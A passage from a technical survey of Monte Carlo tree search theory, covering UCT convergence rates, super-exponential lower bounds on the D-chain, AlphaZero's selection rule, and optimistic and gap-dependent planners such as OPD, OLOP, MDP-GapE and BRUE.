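The theorem requires a finite set of actions, bounded (but possibly random) rewards, a single best action in every state of the tree, and deterministic transitions. Shah and colleagues defend the restriction on transitions by pointing out that Go, chess and Atari games satisfy it, but the corridor doesn't because its floor is unreliable. They also note that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, used a bonus of order t^(1/2)/s, which is also polynomial, although the theorem doesn't cover its form.

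The constants in the O(n^(−1/2)) bound are very large. For the corridor with a sound floor, where nothing is random, putting the gaps into the proof's formulas gives a value of m above 10¹¹ at the root, and the bound on the search error stays above 1, the largest possible reward, until n exceeds 10⁴⁰. A planner that used this bonus would explore almost evenly for an extremely long time. Anyone using the algorithm in practice would choose a much smaller m, which the theorem doesn't cover. In these formulas, m grows at least as the sixth power from one level to the next, so the constant is doubly exponential in the depth. A rate of n^(−1/2) is therefore compatible with trees on which UCT takes hyper-exponentially long.

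### Random transitions

*Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extends the key step to actions with random outcomes, where each action leads to one of finitely many next states with fixed probabilities. If the average reward from each of these states converges and has a polynomial tail, the average reward of the state above them does too.

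Cömer and colleagues' proof treats the random transitions and the choice of action separately. Since the transitions are independent draws, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality shows that each next state occurs with a frequency close to its probability. The average reward of an action, which combines the rewards from its next states, therefore has a polynomial tail. The theorem of Shah and colleagues then covers the choice among actions. Cömer and colleagues state convergence without a rate, but the tail bound implies a rate of the same polynomial type.

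This result still requires a single best action. According to the paper, a user who can estimate the gap between the best two actions can calculate the exploration constants, and then how many simulations are enough for a nearly optimal solution with a chosen probability. The paper calls this powerful for safety-critical uses. But the gap is normally unknown before planning, and the constants have the same problem as before and also depend on the number of next states. The experiment is small too. Over ten random seeds in FrozenLake, a grid world with slippery ice, regret in the square next to the goal fell and varied less as simulations increased.

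### Power means and continuous actions

UCT estimates the value of a state by averaging over all its simulations, including those spent on inferior actions. A power mean gives the better actions more weight:

V̂(s) = ( Σₐ (N(s, a)/N(s)) × Q̂(s, a)^p )^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. Suppose a state has had ten visits, three for an action worth 0.4 and seven for one worth 0.8. The true value is 0.8, and the estimate is 0.68 with p = 1, about 0.70 with p = 2 and about 0.77 with p = 8. The formula needs positive values.

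In 2024 Tuan Dam, Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and Emilie Kaufmann extended power means to problems with finitely many actions and random transitions. They proved that if the value estimates of the next states have polynomial tails, then the estimate for the action leading to them also has a polynomial tail. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025) uses this lemma for continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies at a joint.

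A planner can't try each of infinitely many actions once. Dam's algorithm, Stochastic-Power-HOOT, therefore divides the range of actions into ever smaller regions and samples more from the regions that look promising, using a polynomial bonus. Weichao Mao and colleagues had already proved in *POLY-HOOT* (2020) that, when transitions are deterministic, a similar method with ordinary averages comes arbitrarily close to the optimal value at a polynomial rate.

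Dam proves an error of order n^(−ζ) for random transitions, for some ζ between 0 and 1/2. This error is relative to the best value for a search of fixed depth, so the discounted leaf error must be added to it. The theorem assumes a finite set of states, bounded rewards, suitably tuned parameters, and values that change smoothly between similar actions near the best one.

The exponent ζ depends on the depth, whereas in the theorem for finite action sets depth affects the constant. Dam's formulas imply that ζ shrinks by more than half with each level above the leaves. It is 1/2 at the leaves, at most 1/6 after one level, 1/14 after two and about 1/4,000 after ten. At that rate, halving the error bound would take about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as many simulations.

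Dam's experiments don't show a consistent benefit from the power mean either. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the highest average score was 13,348, compared with 13,231 for POLY-HOOT, and the reported spread was in the thousands for both. The new method did far better on MountainCar, where rewards are rare, scoring 27.3 while all the other methods scored around 0.

### Chang's criticism

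Chang considers the n^(−1/2) rate discouraging and compares it with a method that doesn't use a tree. This method treats each complete policy as one arm of a bandit and runs UCB1 over all of them. The arms have fixed means, so the standard analysis applies, and the error is of order ln n/n. The result holds for random transitions and doesn't require the best policy to be unique. Chang concludes that, except as a heuristic, UCT-based search still lacks theoretical support.

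The comparison's weakness is the number of arms. A policy here specifies an action for every state at every step, so with A actions, X states and H steps there are A^(XH) policies. The corridor's four states give 2¹² = 4,096 policies for three steps, although these produce only four distinct behaviours from the first room. UCB1 has to try every arm once before its bound applies, and it does not use results from one policy to evaluate another that begins with the same moves. Tree search avoids this waste because all simulations that pass through a state contribute to the same averages.

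Chang illustrates the comparison with a deterministic problem that has ten states, two actions and 15 steps. Only the sequence of actions matters, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 arms. If we set the unspecified constants in his two formulas to 1, the bound for UCB1 becomes smaller after about 480 million simulations. His formula for tree search also leaves out algorithmic constants such as m, so the proved bounds could cross at a different point. With random transitions, the same problem has 2¹⁵⁰ policies, or about 10⁴⁵, and UCB1 could never try them all. Chang says that he isn't recommending UCB1 over tree search in practice, and that his aim is to show how little theory explains UCT's success.

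His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that when transitions are random, a tree search has to visit each important next state many times, including an unlikely one with a very high value. The number of simulations it needs can then depend on the number of states, which UCT was supposed to avoid. Kocsis and Szepesvári acknowledged a version of this problem in 2006, noting that if simulations rarely return to the same states, their method does no better than choosing actions at random during the simulations. Suppose the first corridor led to a billion equally likely copies of the second room. At any ordinary budget, almost every simulation would enter a new copy and choose its actions at random from there. The estimate for "go" would stay near 0.392, and UCT would tend to stop in the first room. Sparse sampling avoids this problem by planning ahead from every next state it draws.

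## Trees on which UCT takes astronomically long

UCT can be extremely slow even when nothing is random. Coquelin and Munos (2007) show this in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* with an example called the D-chain. It works like the corridor, but with D rooms, a sound floor and no discounting. In each room the agent can leave or go on. The reward for leaving is 1 − 1/D in the first room, 1 − 2/D in the second, and so on down to 0 in the last. The reward for going on from the last room is 1, so the best policy is to go on every time.

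With D = 5, leaving gives a reward of 0.8 in the first room, then 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the rooms after it. Until a simulation reaches the end of the chain, every simulation that goes on from the first room returns at most 0.6, so leaving looks better by at least 0.2. In the second room, leaving gives 0.6 and going on has returned at most 0.4. In general, until then, going on looks worse than leaving by at least 1/D in every room but the last. Only the exploration bonus can make up the difference, and it has to do so in all of these rooms during the same simulation.

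Each exit leads to a subtree in which all leaves have the same reward, so the problem is a binary tree with 2^D leaves, one of which has a reward of 1. For D = 25, trying every leaf once would take at most 33.6 million simulations.

### The recursion

The calculation is easiest for a variant of UCT with a larger bonus, which Coquelin and Munos also analyzed. If a state has had p visits and the planner has taken an action s times there, the bonus is

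√( √p / s )

This is p^(1/4)/√s, the same form as the bonus in the convergence proof of Shah and colleagues, with the constant set to 1.

Consider the simulation that reaches the goal for the first time. Let m_d be the number of earlier simulations that went on at least d times, so that m₀ is the number of all earlier simulations. At depth d − 1, let m′_d be the number of earlier simulations that left. Leaving there pays 1 − d/D, and going on has returned at most 1 − (d+1)/D on average. Since this simulation goes on, the index for going on must be at least as high as the index for leaving, which requires

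√( √m_(d−1) / m_d ) ≥ 1/D + √( √m_(d−1) / m′_d )

Dropping the last term and rearranging gives

m_(d−1) ≥ ( m_d / D² )²

The number of visits at each depth must therefore be at least the square of the number one level deeper, divided by D⁴. If D = 30 and some depth gets 10 million visits, the depth above it must get at least 123 million, the next 19 billion, and the one after that about 440 trillion.

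### The error in the 2007 proof

The recursion produces growth only once m_d exceeds D⁴, which is 160,000 visits for D = 20. Coquelin and Munos started from two visits near the end of the chain, where the recursion gives (2/400)² = 0.000025, which is true but uninformative.

An algebra error in the proof hid this. Squaring the bound at each level also squares the powers of D already in the denominator, so their exponents should add up to 4(1 + 2 + 4 + …). The proof instead uses 4(1 + 2 + 3 + …), which grows far more slowly, and so gives a lower bound of 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ simulations for D = 20. With the correct exponents, the same calculation gives a lower bound below 1.

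Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired the proof by using the same inequality in two ways. If we drop the 1/D instead of the last term, the inequality implies that m_d is at most m′_d, so that

m_(d−1) ≥ 2 m_d

Doubling is slow, but it works from the first visit. The corrected proof starts with one visit at depth D − 1 and doubles until the count exceeds D⁴ by a factor of two. From there it applies the squaring step up to the root. The number of simulations before the goal is then at least

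2^(2^k), where k = D − 2 − 4 log₂ D, rounded down

The bound is still doubly exponential, but it becomes large only in deeper trees. For D = 30, k is 8 and the bound is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, while exhaustive search needs about a billion simulations. For D = 25, the formula gives only 2¹⁶ = 65,536, fewer than exhaustive search needs. The draft's figure of 2¹⁰²⁴ for this case does not follow from its formula. Applying the doubling and squaring steps one level at a time gives a tighter bound of about 2.8 trillion simulations for D = 25 and 10¹¹¹ for D = 30.

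Orseau and Munos also point out that the original claim holds if the rewards are D times larger, so that neighbouring exits differ by 1 instead of 1/D. The scale matters because the bonus does not grow with the rewards.

### UCT and AlphaZero's rule

For ordinary UCT, with the bonus √(2 ln p/s), the same argument gives

m_(d−1) ≥ exp( m_d / (2D²) )

The number of visits UCT needs at each level is exponential in the number it needs at the level below. Its logarithmic bonus grows so slowly that it must visit a node an enormous number of times before it returns to an action that looks slightly worse. The early growth has to come from doubling, since exp(2/(2D²)) is barely more than 1.

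With D = 16, doubling gives 8,192 visits at depth 2. The exponential step then requires e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million, visits at depth 1 and e^17,356, or about 10⁷⁵³⁷, at the root. Exhaustive search would need 65,536. (The draft gives e^(e^25) for this depth, but its closed formula yields only e³², about 80 trillion.) The transition is abrupt, since the same steps give about 460 million simulations for 15 rooms and a number with about 10¹⁰⁷¹ digits for 17 rooms.

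Orseau and Munos extended the argument to the selection rule of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, whose derivation belongs to a later section. Its bonus is

c_puct × P × √p / (s + 1)

where P is the probability that a learned prior gives the action and c_puct is a constant. They assume a prior that gives both actions a probability of 1/2, and write c for c_puct/2. The recursion is then

m_(d−1) ≥ ( m_d / (cD) )²

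Growth begins at c²D² visits instead of D⁴, so this rule starts taking astronomically long on shorter chains than the square-root bonus does. The closed formula is again 2^(2^k), with k = D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down. For D = 20 and c = 2 it gives 2²⁵⁶, whereas the draft prints 2²⁰⁴⁸. With c = 1 (less exploration), it gives 2¹⁰²⁴.

| Rooms | Leaves in the full tree | Square-root bonus | AlphaZero's rule, c = 1 | UCT |
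|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 4,295 | 512 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 524,288 | 10⁴²⁰ | 6 nested exponentials |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 2.8 × 10¹² | 10⁸⁴⁴⁸ | 10 nested exponentials |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 10¹¹¹ | 10¹⁸⁷²²⁰ | 14 nested exponentials |

(The last three columns are lower bounds on the number of simulations before one reaches the goal, from applying the recursions one level at a time.)

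Even with ten rooms, the bound for AlphaZero's rule is above the 800 simulations per move that AlphaZero used in training. Where an entry is smaller than the number of leaves, the argument is just too weak to show a problem at that depth.

Changing the exploration constant delays the growth but does not prevent it. Multiplying the bonus of UCT or the square-root variant by a constant a has the same effect as replacing D with aD in the recursion. With the factor D that Kocsis and Szepesvári used in their analysis, the lower bound for UCT overtakes exhaustive search at about 26 rooms instead of 14.

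### How much the agent loses

A planner that never finds the goal leaves the first room and receives 1 − 1/D, so its simple regret is 1/D, or only 0.033 with 30 rooms. For many purposes that is a good decision, and UCT makes it after a handful of simulations. UCT takes astronomically long only to gain the last 3%.

The mistake becomes serious if every exit yields half as much reward as before while the goal still yields 1. Leaving the first of 20 rooms then yields 0.475, so the agent loses more than half of the available reward. Neighbouring exits now differ by 1/(2D), which has the same effect on AlphaZero's rule as doubling c. With c = 1 the bound is therefore 2²⁵⁶, as above. Even reaching the goal once wouldn't correct the mistake, because a single reward of 1 hardly changes an average over so many simulations.

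A single misleading reward can make the search take far too long. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, consider a binary tree with one misleading reward α just below the root. The goal is at depth d on the other side, and there are no other rewards. To reach the goal, AlphaZero's rule with c = 1 has to go through the unrewarded side at least 2^(d−1) times. Its bonus there must still be at least α after all these visits, which requires at least (α 2^(d−1))² simulations in total. For α = 0.5 and d = 20, that is about 69 billion, compared with at most 2.1 million steps for breadth-first search, which examines the tree level by level. The bound is quadratic in 2^(d−1) rather than doubly exponential in d, but it would still exceed any ordinary budget.

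### Why the convergence theorems still hold

These lower bounds don't contradict the convergence theorems. Those theorems describe what happens on a fixed tree as the number of simulations n grows, so the tree's depth affects only the constants that the notation O(ln n) or O(n^(−1/2)) leaves out.

Suppose that with the square-root bonus, the error after n simulations is at most K/√n for every n. Until the search reaches the goal, its estimate of the root's value is at most 1 − 1/D, so the error is at least 1/D. If reaching the goal takes at least T simulations, K must be at least about √T/D. With D = 30 and T = 2²⁵⁶, K is at least 10³⁷. The theorem of Shah and colleagues does not cover a bonus with the constant 1, because it requires large enough constants at each level. With those constants, the planner should find the goal sooner, but only by exploring almost evenly.

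For UCT itself, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-UCT*, give an explicit bound as part of a method for choosing workflows for language-model agents. It covers finite trees whose leaves pay fixed rewards, a much narrower class than the problems with random rewards that Kocsis and Szepesvári had in mind. After T simulations, the cumulative regret is at most

A ln(T + 1) + B

where A and B depend on the tree. The proof first shows that UCT eventually visits every action as often as one likes, because the bonus of a neglected action keeps growing. The time this takes is exponential in the number of visits required. It then works up from the leaves. Before the planner can reliably choose between two actions in a state, it must have visited the better one often enough for its average to recover from earlier mistakes further down. The number of visits required grows with the regret bound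 one level down, and the time needed to make them is exponential in that number. Each level therefore adds at least one exponential to B.

In a chain of two rooms, with the exploration constant of UCB1, the formulas give a B of about 10 to the power of 14.6 million. UCT reaches the goal there in its fifth simulation, so the bound is very loose for small trees. In deep trees it resembles the lower bound of Orseau and Munos, which has at least D − 3 log₂ D − 3 nested exponentials, rounded down. Better constants alone could not turn Li and colleagues' result into a practical guarantee for every tree, because it covers the D-chain.

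### What the lower bounds assume

Orseau and Munos assume that a planner arriving in a room for the first time tries leaving before it tries going on. A planner that tries going on first would reach the goal in its first simulation, but swapping the labels of the two actions gives a chain that defeats it. A planner that chooses at random between untried actions may pass the last few rooms by luck. But the chance of skipping ten or more rooms is at most 1 in 512, and each skipped room lowers k by only one.

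The assumption about the prior matters much more. If the prior gives "go on" a probability of 0.9 in every room, the doubling step becomes multiplication by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, per level. With 20 rooms and c_puct = 2, the count then stays far below the level at which squaring takes over, and the argument no longer rules out success within a few dozen simulations. By contrast, a prior that favours leaving shrinks the bonus for going on and makes the early growth faster. The lower bound for AlphaZero's rule therefore applies to a search whose prior gives no useful guidance. A well-trained network may do much better, or it may do worse if it has learned to favour the early exits.

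The planner must also keep returning to outcomes it already knows. Because the rewards are fixed, a planner could mark each subtree as finished once it has seen every leaf in it, and never enter it again. It would then take no longer than exhaustive search. If each exit led to a single end state instead of a subtree, D + 1 simulations would be enough. To exclude this shortcut, Orseau and Munos suggest an infinite tree, where something always remains unexplored behind every exit. Large games are closer to this case, because no program could exhaust the subtree behind an early move. Random rewards would also prevent a planner from finishing a leaf after one visit, but Orseau and Munos note that randomness would make the analysis much harder.

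None of this shows how often such chains occur outside constructed examples. The evidence about traps in chess and Go is relevant to that question.

### Depth-scaled bonuses and flat UCB

Coquelin and Munos trace the problem to UCT's index, which, unlike UCB1's in an ordinary bandit, is not a true upper confidence bound. In the D-chain, continuing from the first room has a true value of 1, but its average comes mostly from simulations that left in later rooms, and the bonus is too small to cover the difference. They propose two ways to restore valid bounds.

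Their modified UCT gives larger bonuses to nodes nearer the root, because a bias in the average takes longer to disappear when there are more levels below. For a node at depth d with n visits, the bonus is

(k_d + 1) √( 2 ln(1/β_n) / n ) + (3^(D−d) − 1)/(2n)

Here k_d is about 1.71 × (2.41^(D−d) − 1), and β_n is β/(2Nn(n+1)), with N the number of nodes and β the probability of failure that the user accepts. With probability at least 1 − β, the cumulative regret after n simulations is at most

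1.71 × (2.41^D − 1) × √( 2n ln(1/β_n) ) + (3^D − 1)/2

for every n. The regret is thus exponential in the depth, with no second exponential on top. To see what this means for the D-chain, note that every simulation that misses the goal loses at least 1/D, so a planner that never reached it would have a regret of at least n/D. With D = 30 and β = 0.01, the bound falls below n/D at about 8 × 10²⁸ simulations, so modified UCT must have reached the goal by then.

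The drawback of modified UCT is that it can't take advantage of easy trees. Coquelin and Munos give the example of a tree in which every leaf on one side of the root has reward 0 and every leaf on the other side has reward 1. Ordinary UCT soon concentrates on the better side, but modified UCT samples both sides almost equally for a time exponential in the depth. This is because its bonus at the root is large enough to allow for a hidden reward, even though this tree has none.

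Flat UCB treats every leaf of the tree as a separate arm. The index of a leaf is its average plus a bonus, and the index of any other node is the highest index among its children. Since each leaf has a fixed mean, the ordinary bandit analysis applies. With probability at least 1 − β, the cumulative regret never exceeds

40 × (2^D / Δ) × ln( 2^(D+1) / (Δ²β) )

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best leaf and an inferior one. This bound does not grow with n, but it does require a gap, whereas the bound for modified UCT holds however close the leaves are. For the chain with 30 rooms and β = 0.01, it implies that at most about 10¹⁵ simulations miss the goal. Like Chang's bandit over complete policies, flat UCB gives up the sharing of results within a branch. It must try every leaf at least once, so with 800 simulations it cannot get through a binary tree of ten levels.

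Both methods allow for random rewards, which partly explains why their bounds are worse than the billion simulations of exhaustive search. For deterministic problems, Orseau and colleagues propose root-LTS, which starts a separate search from every node it visits. It divides its effort among these searches in proportion to weights that can depend on the rewards found so far, which limits the share spent on misleading rewards. In the D-chain, with the rewards as weights, root-LTS reaches the goal within (D + 1) × 2^D steps, or about 33 billion for D = 30. If the goal instead lies below the exit halfway along the chain, root-LTS needs at most about 2 million steps, because the reward at that exit now leads the search toward the goal. Orseau and colleagues caution that these examples don't show that root-LTS is better than Monte Carlo tree search in general, especially in games against an opponent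 or problems with random outcomes.

Coquelin and Munos also describe a compromise between UCT and flat UCB, in which the user supplies a limit for each depth on how much the leaves within a branch can differ. A limit of 0 essentially gives UCT, and no limit gives flat UCB. With a correct limit in between, the planner can abandon a poor branch without trying every leaf. If the limit also shrinks geometrically with depth, the regret bound depends mainly on the number of nearly optimal leaves rather than the number of leaves in the whole tree.

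## Optimistic planning and bounds that depend on the problem

The compromise between UCT and flat UCB requires the user to specify a bound on how much the values of leaves within a branch can differ. Discounting provides such a bound automatically. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the discounted rewards after the first d steps add up to at most γ^d/(1 − γ), so two action sequences that share their first d actions can't differ in value by more than that.

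In 2008 Jean-François Hren and Rémi Munos used this fact to build a planner called optimistic planning for deterministic systems (OPD). Leurent, Blanco and colleagues restate the planner and its proof in a slightly more general form in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2019).

### Expanding the most promising leaf

OPD grows a tree of action sequences, with K actions at each node, by repeating two steps:

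1. For each leaf, add up the discounted rewards on the path to it. If the leaf is at depth d, add γ^d/(1 − γ), the most that could still follow.
2. Expand the leaf with the highest total by trying all K actions there.

When time runs out, OPD returns the first action of the sequence that has collected the most reward.

Suppose that every state has two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and that γ is 0.9. The best possible value is 10. A sequence that always takes the action with reward 1 has an upper bound of 10, but a single action with reward 0 permanently lowers the bound below 10, so OPD never expands a leaf that follows such an action. After 45 expansions, or 90 simulator calls, it has reached the effective horizon of 44 steps, where there are 17.6 trillion possible action sequences.

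The proof of the guarantee is short. Let v∗ be the best value. The best sequence always runs through some leaf, and the upper bound of that leaf is at least v∗. The leaf that OPD expands has the highest upper bound of all, so its bound is at least v∗ too. If it lies at depth d, its path has already collected at least v∗ − γ^d/(1 − γ). The action that OPD finally returns has collected at least as much, so its simple regret is at most

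γ^d/(1 − γ)

where d is the depth of the deepest node that OPD has expanded.

Unlike the convergence rates for UCT, this bound contains no unknown constants, and the planner can read d off its own tree when it stops. With two actions and γ = 0.9, 800 expansions always reach a depth of at least 9, which limits the regret to 3.9 out of a possible 10. In the example above, 800 expansions reach a depth of 799, and the limit is about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. OPD's guarantee is never worse than that of breadth-first search, which builds the shallowest possible tree for a given number of nodes, so the D-chain can't trap OPD as it traps UCT.

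### The near-optimal branching factor

The depth OPD reaches depends on how many sequences it can't yet exclude. By the argument above, it expands a node at depth d only if the node's value is within γ^d/(1 − γ) of v∗. Suppose that, at every sufficiently large depth, at most a proportion cε^β of the nodes have values within ε of v∗. The number of nodes that OPD might expand at depth d is then at most

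c × (γ^d/(1 − γ))^β × K^d = c′κ^d, where κ = Kγ^β and c′ = c/(1 − γ)^β

The number κ is the near-optimal branching factor, which lies between 1 and K. If κ is above 1, reaching depth d takes on the order of κ^d expansions at most, so n expansions reach a depth of at least log n/log κ minus a constant. Substituting this depth into γ^d/(1 − γ) gives

simple regret = O( n^(−log(1/γ)/log κ) )

If κ = 1, the number of candidates per level stays bounded, the depth grows in proportion to n, and the regret falls exponentially, as γ^(n/c′).

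| κ | Budget factor for half the regret, γ = 0.9 | Budget factor for half the regret, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.5 | 14 | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 716 |
| 1.01 | 1.07 | 2.0 |

With two actions, κ = 2 means that OPD can exclude almost nothing, and the factor of 96 is the same as in the lower bound for sparse sampling. A modest reduction in κ greatly reduces the computation that planning needs. But how small κ has to be depends on the discount factor, since at γ = 0.99 planning needs a lot of computation even when κ is 1.1.

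A large κ doesn't always mean that the decision is hard. If all sequences have the same value, κ equals K, although every action is right. The value of κ also doesn't describe what happens at shallow depths. In the three-room corridor with a sound floor, going on is worth 0.81 and stopping 0.4. If the simulator reports when a run has ended, OPD solves the problem in three expansions. If the end is instead just another state where both actions give a reward of 0, OPD returns "go" after seven expansions, but its upper bounds don't rule out "stop" until it has expanded every node on that side down to depth 30. Until then, the rewards that might still follow exceed the difference of 0.41. By that time OPD has also expanded every node that follows the reward of 1, down to depth 62, because those nodes have higher upper bounds, which brings the total to more than 10¹⁸ nodes.

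### Unknown reward scales and uncertain models

OPD's bounds can be computed only if the largest possible reward is known. *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* (Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues, 2019) removes this requirement. All leaves at the same depth have the same allowance for future rewards, so a planner can rank them by collected reward alone. The paper's method for noiseless rewards works down the tree level by level. At depth h it expands the ⌊h_max/h⌋ nodes with the most collected reward, where h_max = ⌊n/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)⌋ and n is the number of expansions. With 800 expansions, h_max is 110, so the planner expands 11 nodes at depth 10 and one at depth 110.

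This matches OPD's rate up to logarithmic factors, and improves on it when values within a branch differ by less than discounting alone would allow. A related planner, PlaTγPOOS, handles random rewards without knowing the range of the noise, if the transitions are deterministic. When there is no noise, it recovers the fast rate of deterministic planning.

Leurent and colleagues address uncertainty about the model with a planner that searches for the action sequence with the best worst case over a finite list of deterministic models. It simulates each sequence in every model and scores it by its lowest total reward. It compares sequences by these scores because finding the best continuation separately in each model and then taking the minimum can lead to a suboptimal plan. The regret rate is the same as OPD's, with κ defined by worst-case values.

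One test used a driving simulator in which a car with five possible manoeuvres approached a roundabout without knowing where the other cars were heading. Over 100 episodes, the robust planner's lowest return was 8.99, compared with 2.09 for a planner that picked one of the candidate models at random and 9.83 for one that had the true model. The guarantee applies to the real world only if the true model is among the candidates.

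### Random outcomes and fixed action sequences

When outcomes are random, a single simulation no longer reveals the reward of a sequence. Sébastien Bubeck and Munos extended optimistic planning to this case in 2010 with open-loop optimistic planning (OLOP). *Practical Open-Loop Optimistic Planning* (Leurent and Maillard, 2019) analyses OLOP and proposes an improved version.

OLOP divides its budget of n simulator calls into M trajectories of L steps each. With n = 800 and γ = 0.9, its formula gives 44 trajectories of 18 steps. The upper bound for a sequence of h actions is

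Σ γ^t × ( average reward at step t + √(2 ln M / T_t) ) + γ^(h+1)/(1 − γ)

where T_t is the number of trajectories that began with the same t actions. Sequences that begin alike therefore share their data. OLOP plays the sequence with the highest bound, after lowering each sequence's bound to the smallest bound among its beginnings, and finally recommends the sequence it has played most.

For any κ′ above the near-optimal branching factor, and up to logarithmic factors, the expected simple regret is of order

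n^(−log(1/γ)/log κ′) if γ√κ′ > 1, and n^(−1/2) otherwise

For γ = 0.9, the two cases meet at κ′ = 1.23. Above that value, the exponent is the same as for deterministic problems, so noise affects only the constants and logarithmic factors. Below it, the need to average out noise limits how fast regret falls, so halving the regret takes about four times the budget even when κ is close to 1.

Bubeck and Munos reported no experiments. Leurent and Maillard ran OLOP and found that it starts by sampling uniformly. The bonus can push the estimated reward of a step above 1, which the true reward cannot exceed. While the estimate is above 1 at every step, a longer sequence has a higher bound than its own beginning, so OLOP's lowering step gives all sequences with the same first action the same bound. In the example with 44 trajectories, an action whose average reward is 0.5 needs 31 plays before its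 bound falls below 1.

Their version, KL-OLOP, replaces the bonus with a bound that stays between 0 and 1. The bound is the largest mean q for which T × d(average, q) is at most 2 ln M + 2 ln ln M. Here T is the number of plays, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly a coin with bias q fits the observed average. KL-OLOP has the same asymptotic regret bound as OLOP, and Leurent and Maillard report results an order of magnitude better. They also store only the part of the tree the planner has explored, which avoids processing 2¹⁸ sequences in the example.

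Both planners compare fixed sequences of actions, which can't depend on the states the agent reaches. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.6 now or enter a corridor that leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 1 is behind the left door in one room and behind the right door in the other, and the agent can see which room it is in. With γ = 0.9, entering the corridor and choosing the door after seeing the room is worth 0.9. But any fixed sequence that enters the corridor finds the reward only half the time and is worth 0.45, so OLOP takes the 0.6. More simulations don't change this, and replanning after every step doesn't help because the agent never enters the corridor. In deterministic problems, the best fixed sequence is worth as much as the best policy, since the agent can predict every state it will reach.

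### Planning over policies

To let actions depend on earlier outcomes, a planner has to consider policies, which far outnumber action sequences. With two actions and two possible outcomes per action, a five-step policy contains up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices, so there are about 2.1 billion policies but only 32 action sequences.

Balázs Szörényi, Gunnar Kedenburg and Munos published a planner of this type, StOP, in 2014. Jean-Bastien Grill, Michal Valko and Munos followed with TrailBlazer in 2016. Both aim for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and decide for themselves when to stop. StOP returns an action and TrailBlazer an estimate of the current state's value. Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity*, give the number of simulator calls for problems where each action has at most B possible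 next states, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- StOP: (1/ε)^(2 + log κ/log(1/γ))
- TrailBlazer: (1/ε)^max(2, log(Bκ)/log(1/γ))

Each result defines κ differently, and StOP's κ can be as large as BK, so the two formulas don't show which planner is faster on a given problem. In TrailBlazer's formula, randomness greatly increases the number of calls needed, even at κ = 1. With two outcomes per action and γ = 0.9, halving the error takes 96 times as many calls.

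Neither planner is practical. StOP stores policies explicitly, and Bartlett and colleagues describe its running time as exponential. TrailBlazer makes a very large number of recursive calls even in small problems, partly because its confidence bounds are wide.

Jonsson and colleagues' planner, MDP-GapE, simulates ordinary trajectories from the current state, as UCT does. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every action it has tried, allowing for errors in the estimated rewards and transition probabilities. At the root, it considers two candidates, the current best guess and the strongest challenger, and plays the one whose value is more uncertain. Below the root, it takes the action with the highest upper bound. It stops when the challenger's upper bound is less than ε above the best guess's lower bound.

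The number of calls for a horizon of H steps is of order

Σₐ H²(BK)^(H−1) B / max(Δₐ, Δ, ε)²

where Δₐ is the gap between the best first action and action a, and Δ is the smallest gap of any inferior first action. In the corridor with the unreliable floor, B and K are 2, H is 3, and the gap is 0.256. For ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 8,800 calls, compared with 5.8 million if the gap did not appear in it. MDP-GapE needs no advance knowledge of the gap, since it stops once its bounds have separated.

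However, the bound depends on the gaps only at the first action. The factor (BK)^(H−1) remains, and for a horizon of 44 steps it is about 8 × 10²⁵. Jonsson and colleagues report that MDP-GapE works well in experiments, which suggests that it often stops much earlier than the bound implies. Because the algorithm runs until its stopping condition holds, an agent with a fixed budget may run out first.

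### BRUE's exponential rate

Simple regret falls only polynomially under UCB1, but exponentially when a planner plays all arms in rotation. Feldman and Domshlak extended this result to trees with a planner called BRUE. They argue that each simulation in UCT has two conflicting purposes: finding the best action in a state, and estimating that action's value, which is needed to evaluate the states above.

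BRUE separates exploration from value estimation within each simulation. It chooses actions uniformly at random down to a certain depth, then takes the actions that currently look best, and uses the outcome to update only the last randomly chosen action. The switching depth goes through all levels in turn, starting at the bottom. Uniform exploration prevents BRUE from neglecting a good action after a run of bad luck. The rewards become more accurate as the search below improves, because the second part of each simulation follows the best known actions.

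For a horizon of H steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a single best policy, the expected simple regret after n simulations is at most

H c e^(−c′n)

The constants depend on H, the number of actions K, the probability p of the least likely outcome, and the smallest gap d between the two best actions when one step remains. The rate c′ is

c′ = 3 d^(2H−2) p^(2H−1) / ( 2H × 16^(H−1) × (H!)² × K^(2H) )

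In the corridor, with K = 2, H = 3, p = 0.1 and d = 0.4, c′ is about 2 × 10⁻¹³ and c is about 10³⁹. The bound gives no information until about 400 trillion simulations, and after that each halving of the regret takes another 3 trillion. With six rooms, the bound becomes informative at about 4 × 10³³ simulations. This is still much better than hyper-exponential growth, but the exponential rate gives no guarantee at a budget of 800 simulations.

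Jonsson and colleagues say BRUE needs far fewer calls, of order H⁴(BK)^H/Δ², or about 79,000 here, ignoring constants and logarithms. That formula doesn't contain p, and it doesn't follow from the constants in Feldman and Domshlak's theorem.

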